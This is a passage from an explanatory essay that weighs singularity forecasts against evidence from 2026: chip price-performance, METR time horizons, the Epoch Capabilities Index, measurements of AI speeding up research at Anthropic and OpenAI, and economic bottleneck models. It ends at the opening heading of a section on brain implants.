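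Most of the forecasters were right, however, to expect that AI would have little effect on economic output and employment by now. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high. The tests and revenue figures show that AI became more capable and that customers paid for it, but a singularity would require much larger effects.

The world's population in 1987 was, if anything, higher than von Foerster's equation had predicted, even though its growth had already slowed. Being ahead of a forecast is therefore weak evidence that a trend will continue. AI, unlike population, was still improving on the faster trend in 2026, and that speed of improvement is a better guide than whether AI has beaten a forecast.

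Todd's comparison allows a rough correction to some of the dates that are still open. He found that what company heads expected in six months usually took six to eighteen, up to three times as long. Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was 29 months away when he set it, so the same correction would put it between March 2028 and early 2033. *AI 2027* forecast superintelligence about 32 months after its publication. At 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it forecast, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029.

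The second calculation is less reliable. Most of the scenario's progress comes near the end, when AI has taken over AI research and is advancing much faster, so earlier events are poor evidence about that period. Altman's goal is for an event before any such acceleration, but it is much further ahead than the six-month claims Todd checked, and errors in AI forecasts have tended to be larger over longer periods.

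## Whether computing power and AI ability are still growing exponentially

Most forecasts that are still open extend one of two trends. Kurzweil's extends the fall in the cost of computing, and many forecasts of self-improving AI extend the rise in AI's measured ability. As of late 2026, computing is getting cheaper too slowly to meet Kurzweil's dates, while AI's measured ability is rising faster than it did before 2024.

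### Three measures of computing power

Growth in transistor density, the number of transistors that fit into a given area of a chip, has slowed the most. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production with a new process in 2020 and has since introduced two more generations, the latest in late 2025. By TSMC's own figures, the first of these raised the density of a typical chip by about 30 per cent and the second by about 15 per cent. Density therefore rose to about 1.5 times its 2020 level in five and a half years, or 8 per cent a year, compared with the 35 per cent a year that Bloom and colleagues measured up to 2014.

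Chip designers have found another way to add transistors, by joining chips in one package. Nvidia's main AI chip had 80 billion transistors in 2022. Its successor two years later joined two large chips and had 208 billion, although the manufacturing process had hardly changed. Kurzweil expects this kind of substitution when progress in a technology levels off, but two chips cost more to make than one, so the price of each calculation doesn't fall in proportion to the rise in transistors.

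Kurzweil's dates depend on price-performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI chips was improving by around 30 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles every two years and eight months, twice as long as the sixteen months Kurzweil reported the same year. Part of the difference may be that newer chips do less precise arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI's estimate holds precision constant. The slower rate would move the billionfold mark in Kurzweil's 2045 calculation to about 2085 using his more generous starting point for the early 2030s, or about 2111 using the other.

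The total computing used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster, four- to fivefold a year since 2010 according to Epoch AI. Better chips explain only a small part of this. Companies also bought far more of them, ran them for longer and switched to less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs was rising about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would go from $1 billion to $1 trillion in about eight years, so growth has to slow unless AI brings in enough revenue to pay for it.

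### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that by about 2020, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, which he estimated at 10^16 calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, is a convenient test of this forecast. The card calculates faster when it works with less precise numbers. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values and a 4-bit number only sixteen, but circuits for 4-bit numbers are much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip.

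| Precision | Calculations per second | Against 10^14 | Against 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | about half | 180 times too slow |
| 16-bit | 1.1 × 10^14 | about equal | 90 times too slow |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 9 times as fast | 11 times too slow |
| 4-bit, skipping some zeros | 1.8 × 10^15 | 18 times as fast | almost 6 times too slow |

By Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain's computing speed, the milestone had still not been reached five years after the date he gave. Adjusting his $1,000 for inflation since 2005 would raise the speeds in the table by about 60 per cent, which isn't enough. The card does reach his lower estimate of 10^14, which he had rounded up to be cautious, at any precision of 16 bits or less. His 2001 formula is further off. It gives 5 × 10^16 for 2025, about 28 times the highest speed in the table and 900 times the lowest.

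Counting 4-bit arithmetic may be reasonable. In 2015, neuroscientists at the Salk Institute found that connections in part of a rat's brain came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is less than 5 bits of information each. But memory matters as well as speed. The card has 16 gigabytes, so if each of the brain's roughly 10^14 connections needed one byte, storing them all would take more than 6,000 such cards.

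Progress for ordinary buyers also seems to have been slow. Nvidia's RTX 3080, which cost $699 in September 2020, offered about three-quarters as many calculations per dollar as the newer card, at both 32-bit and 4-bit precision. Calculations per dollar therefore rose by only about a third in more than four years, or 60 per cent after inflation.

### Shortages, debt and local opposition

In 2026 part of the price trend reversed, as the growth of AI made computing more expensive for a buyer with $1,000. The market researcher IDC estimates that orders and supply agreements for AI data centres take up about half of the world's memory manufacturing capacity. It expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of both phones and personal computers to fall by about 14 per cent.

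A shortage caused by high demand usually ends when manufacturers build more factories, so one bad year is weak evidence about the long-term trend. The pressures on total computing power could last longer. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risk, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. An index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter in October and November. Investors still put about $81 billion into Anthropic when it went public in November, but growth that relies on ever larger sums could slow if investors lose confidence.

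Companies also need sites for their chips. On 3 November, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Builders can go elsewhere, including abroad, so the votes are more likely to delay construction than to stop it, but even a delay matters to a forecast in which computing power doubles every six months.

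### How METR measures a time horizon

Cheaper and more plentiful computing matters to the forecasts because it is supposed to produce more capable AI. The best-known measure of the result is METR's time horizon. Ordinary test scores can't show whether ability is growing exponentially, because they stop at 100 per cent. Task length has no such limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

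1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a score that a computer can work out.
2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where there are too few.
3. An AI agent attempts each task about six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which gives its chance of completing a task of any length.
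5. The time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50 per cent.

If t is the length of a task and h the agent's time horizon, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent completes 80 per cent of tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon, and 20 per cent of tasks four times as long as its time horizon.

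The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work, since agents usually finish much faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the tasks, so someone who already knew the project might do the same work in much less time.

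Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found that the time horizon had doubled faster for recent models, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
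|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, an AI had reached half that horizon.

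The ranges widen because METR had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable, and in November it published results from a set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is slower than 89 days, but it doesn't show a slowdown, because a different choice of tasks can account for the whole difference. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days, which is almost exactly 3.6 months.

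### The S-curve with a turning point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted the S-curve to the time horizons of 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, each the best of its time. The curve's turning point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

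An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at its turning point. On the tasks behind the data, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A turning point between the two implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair, because the two curves minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so each doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues fit the number of minutes, so the early models barely affect the curve. Putting GPT-4's horizon at a few seconds instead of five minutes would count as no worse an error than putting GPT-5's at 133 minutes instead of 138. The fit therefore depends on about half a dozen recent models, released over little more than a year.

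Later models have far exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in the data, had a time horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, though the range around that estimate included 200 minutes. METR's newer tasks tend to give recent models longer horizons and might have raised the ceiling to about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than double that higher ceiling, and a 40-hour working week is eight times the ceiling.

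Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats AI's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for *reasoning*, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. In their fit, the basic models passed their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve follows METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. They argue that progress will stop unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along, whereas Kurzweil, who also describes progress as a series of S-curves, is confident that the next one will arrive.

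METR's November results count against the predicted date, since the horizon kept doubling after July. Results also count against it from a test in which models must answer without writing out any reasoning, which is fairly close to what Ge and colleagues mean by basic ability. Researchers who extrapolated from such results up to April 2026 expected models to manage seven-minute tasks by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at between eight minutes and an hour already, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes, so the basic models were evidently not about to level off.

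Still, Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. METR raises the same objection to S-curves as Sandberg and colleagues, that early data hardly constrain the curve's ceiling.

### Whether an hour always means the same thing

A different criticism concerns the vertical axis of METR's chart. In October 2026, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data.

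They found that tasks get harder fairly steadily as they get longer, except between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Their curve predicted results on tasks held back from the analysis better than METR's did, and most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era models.

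This changes some of the individual figures but not the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. They also scored each system's underlying ability without reference to time, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly. METR's line therefore seems to track ability well but to give the wrong number of minutes in places. The time labels matter most for the longest tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with length beyond about 30 hours, so a horizon of several weeks could be easier or harder to reach than the chart suggests.

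The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about them and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its calculations that had inflated some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The trend's slope is therefore more reliable than its current level.

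None of these checks shows whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared the trend with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI. For the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, estimates extended from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extended trend implied.

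Some of the gap comes from how the comparison was made. The long horizons were inferred from other test scores, not measured, and employees sometimes ask for things that no one could do, which lowers the success rate at every task length. But these problems probably don't explain all of a gap of more than 30-fold. Real tasks often have vague instructions and no automatic way to check the answer. METR's November study included a few such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. The exponential trend is well established for work that a computer can mark, but much less so for work that needs judgement.

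### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on a wider range of tests. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, or standard test, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. The index can then compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as scores from other models link the tests the two were given. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

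The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and 24 above GPT-5's score fifteen months earlier, a gain of about 19 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates Anthropic's models have advanced on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to three times. Progress had also sped up in early 2024 on both the index and the time horizon. *METR Time Horizons* takes this as a sign that the earlier speed-up was not just an effect of METR's choice of coding tasks.

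On any one benchmark, each extra point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, as with chess ratings, so a linear rise in the index means exponential growth in those odds. It is less clear how much a point matters in practice, because nothing connects points to hours of work or economic value.

A single overall score also hides differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software. Scores can also depend heavily on the test set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's system, according to EconoTimes (2026).

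Once models score close to 100 per cent on a test, it can't measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath. The index then relies on newer tests, and researchers tend to write tests that a computer can mark.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes what happened when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work (Hong, 2026). None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on this work. The index can therefore rise above its trend without showing how close AI is to replacing Epoch AI's employees.

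### How soon the curves would separate

Data of this kind can rule out a particular ceiling, as it did with the one at about three hours. It can't rule out a higher one. Suppose the time horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. It might go on doubling every 3.6 months, fall back to the old pace of seven months, or be at the turning point of an S-curve with a ceiling of 80 hours. The horizon, in hours, would then be:

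| Months later | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71 | 54 | 51 |
| 6 | 127 | 72 | 61 |
| 12 | 403 | 131 | 73 |

After three months, the columns differ by less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. After a year, the fast exponential is more than five times as high as the S-curve, so even a poor measurement should be enough to tell them apart.

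By then, though, METR would need tasks that take a person ten weeks, and someone would have to spend ten weeks on each timed attempt. In January 2026 it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The title of its November study (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". If the trend changes, it may do so at a task length that nobody has timed.

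## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI's measured abilities are improving faster than they did before 2024, but this doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. An explosion would require AI to be causing the faster progress, and its contribution to keep growing as it improved. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is causing faster progress at one company, Anthropic, but nobody has yet shown that its contribution keeps growing as it improves.

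### Asking researchers

Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them are easy to collect but not very reliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

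In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

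### Hours of agent work at OpenAI

Records of what AI agents do are more objective. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for the company's research organisation. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, whereas before June their total running time had been less than people's. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000.

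The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, summed across agents running at the same time, including those that other agents launch. If a researcher has six agents work on the same bug for four hours each and keeps one of the fixes, that counts as three agent-workdays, even if a person could have fixed the bug in an hour. An agent that found the fix in half the time would be more useful but would lower the figure.

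OpenAI doesn't treat agent hours as research output, and it expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest. It also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had grown too, so agents may not account for the whole increase. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

How often agents succeed is a better measure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's November update for research tasks that agents completed without human help:

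| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

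Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates don't show how well agents would do the work researchers keep for themselves. If researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the table understates the improvement. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those may include many of the tasks that need the most judgement.

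### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether better AI is arriving sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates that question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

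METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the evidence it could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
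| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and is progressing at twice that old pace with it, a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

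The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in the computing power used to train AI, doesn't account for the acceleration. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR offered no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

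Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Publishing it might therefore have let outsiders test METR's judgement without settling the question.

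### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began large-scale training of models to reason step by step. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same method a year later. AI agents can't explain OpenAI's earlier speed-up, because in 2024 they weren't good enough to help much.

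This is a serious alternative, and it fits fairly well with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But METR had seen Anthropic's internal data on this kind of training and still thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If a new training method caused the speed-up, Anthropic's progress should now continue at a steady, faster rate. If AI's help with research caused it, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve, and OpenAI's should speed up a second time.

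One unusually good model might also explain part of the speed-up. Mowshowitz says the scores of publicly released models could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make this hard to believe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the data quite well. That would still be a clear acceleration, though smaller than METR's estimate.

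### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As METR's Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models improving twice as fast as they did at their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

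In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

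In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had done so. The company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment a few days earlier that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

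An estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 can't show whether the true figure has passed 2. The policy requires only an expectation from Anthropic, so the company's statement is partly a forecast and shouldn't count as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

### Tests on unfinished research

Most of the evidence of faster progress comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, where the answers are less clear, and found that none met the standard of an employee. The six models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

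Epoch AI's staff graded the work by hand. Measured against the employee standard, Fable averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a particular problem for automated research, because an agent that can't recognise a better result can't easily improve on its own.

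The test used tasks from one organisation, Epoch AI, which mostly studies AI instead of building it. Fable and Astra were both less than two weeks old when Epoch AI published the results in November 2026, but newer models may do better. A model that falls short of an employee can still be useful, since employees can correct its mistakes.

In 2026, researchers tried another design, the "shadow evaluation", in which agents try to answer the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agents can't have seen the answer in their training data, and the graders know the problem unusually well. But the authors may favour their own approach. They have also already done the important work of choosing a question worth answering, so a good result would show that agents can carry out a research project, but not that they can choose one.

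### Whether human judgement limits the gain

AI can already do some parts of research much faster than people. How much this speeds up the whole depends on the parts it can't do. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject with AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four views of what might happen:

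- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the work and soon overcomes each bottleneck, so research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share of the work, but each round of research produces too little improvement to sustain the next, so progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, but the tasks it can't do hold back the rest.
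- **Expanding pie:** AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI does a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
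| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If people have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than five times as fast, however good AI is at everything else. This limit rises steeply as the share of work left to people approaches zero. How much AI could eventually speed up research therefore depends on whether some work, such as choosing what to study, will stay beyond AI. Epoch AI's results suggest that people are still needed for this with current models, but not that they will be with future ones.

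Evidence about code can test the strictest version of this view. In a discussion Thomas Kwa of METR started about what Anthropic's code output implies, one reader worked through an example. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could only double the time they spend on the other work, and so at most double their output of useful code. If that output more than doubles, the other work can't be such a strict bottleneck. But the extra code may be worth less. Another reader could test product ideas more easily than before but found good ones only about as often.

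### Whether computing power limits the gain

AI researchers learn a lot from experiments, which need chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than it has now, it would have far more ideas than it could test. But better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If C is computing power, L is research labour and the two matter equally at the start, the usual formula is:

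research effort = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ). When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. If labour grows while computing power stays the same, research effort rises by these factors:

| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
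| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

Research effort can at most double if the elasticity is 0.5, but has no limit if it is 2. The columns are close together at first, so a modest speed-up can't show which elasticity is right. To make research 1.7 times as fast, for instance, AI would have to increase labour about 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 2, or about fivefold with an elasticity of 0.5. Telling these apart requires knowing how much useful labour AI now adds, which agent hours don't measure.

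OpenAI's records suggest that chips are already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model because of concerns about its hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent, and work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which suggests that OpenAI could use more chips even without more researchers, though it doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

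METR, however, saw no bottleneck at Anthropic likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the economic modeller Tom Davidson argues that Anthropic's progress rules out the strongest bottleneck view, that extra labour hardly helps unless the chip supply also grows faster. But he thinks chips could still become a bottleneck later, which he always found the most plausible version of the view. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers would need larger training runs to discover them.

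Past data can't settle whether research labour can replace computing power, because AI companies have usually added researchers and chips at the same time. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the two in 2025 with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model, labour could replace computing power fairly easily. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, they found that it could not.

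The same problem affects the returns parameter, r, which says whether progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. In November 2025 Whitfill and Anson Ho, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, argued that only experiments could determine r. A company could, for example, randomly assign different numbers of chips and AI agents to similar research teams and compare how much each team improved a model. This would remove the correlation between chips and labour. But it would be expensive, and results from small teams over a few months might not hold for a whole company.

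### Telling one speed-up from continuing acceleration

A one-time doubling of speed would have very different consequences from an intelligence explosion. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without compounding, and he thinks that would be more than people could handle.

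The workshop participants doubted that new evidence would settle the argument in advance, because each side could explain it away. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a basic weakness, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. When AI automated more tasks, those who expected slow progress replied that these were the easy ones.

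Both sides would find it harder to explain away a measurement they had agreed on beforehand. The simplest is whether the pace keeps rising. Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If that rate held steady or doubled smoothly over the next year, the index would gain:

| After | Steady rate | Rate that doubles in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 points | 8 points |
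| 6 months | 15 points | 17 points |
| 12 months | 29 points | 42 points |

After three months, the difference is smaller than the 1.6 to 1.7 point gap dprkay found between what appear to be two versions of the same model. After a year, the difference should be obvious, but by then much of the acceleration would have happened. METR (2026) notes that this kind of measure always lags because the gains appear only once a company has built the model.

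AI progress could speed up because a company was buying more chips, so a rising pace wouldn't prove that AI was improving itself. A better test is how quickly the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed loss is falling. If it fell faster and faster while the supply of chips for experiments grew at its usual rate, software research would be accelerating. It would also help to measure each link in the feedback loop separately, as Davidson does: how much useful labour a better model supplies, how much that labour adds to research, and how much the research improves the next model. If any link weakened enough, the acceleration would stop, even if the others were getting stronger.

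Toner and colleagues suggest other signs to look for inside AI companies, though these would also lag behind progress. One is how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, which would show how far a company trusts the AI's judgement. Another is whether human researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do. If they do, the expanding pie view is probably right. If they intervene less and less and no new work replaces what they have handed over, a major bottleneck is disappearing.

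Most of this information is available only to the AI companies. OpenAI says that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, and it has begun to do so voluntarily. Anthropic let METR study its bottlenecks but then redacted that part of the analysis.

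## Whether people are merging with machines

If AI is speeding up its own development, people who hope to merge with it have less time to do so. Kurzweil expects people to start connecting their brains to computers in the 2030s and to extend their minds millions of times over by 2045. By late 2026, brain implants were letting a small number of paralysed people talk and use computers. The implants mostly carry commands out of the brain, much more slowly than ordinary speech, and send very little information back in. Nobody yet runs part of their thinking on a computer.

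### From electrode to word

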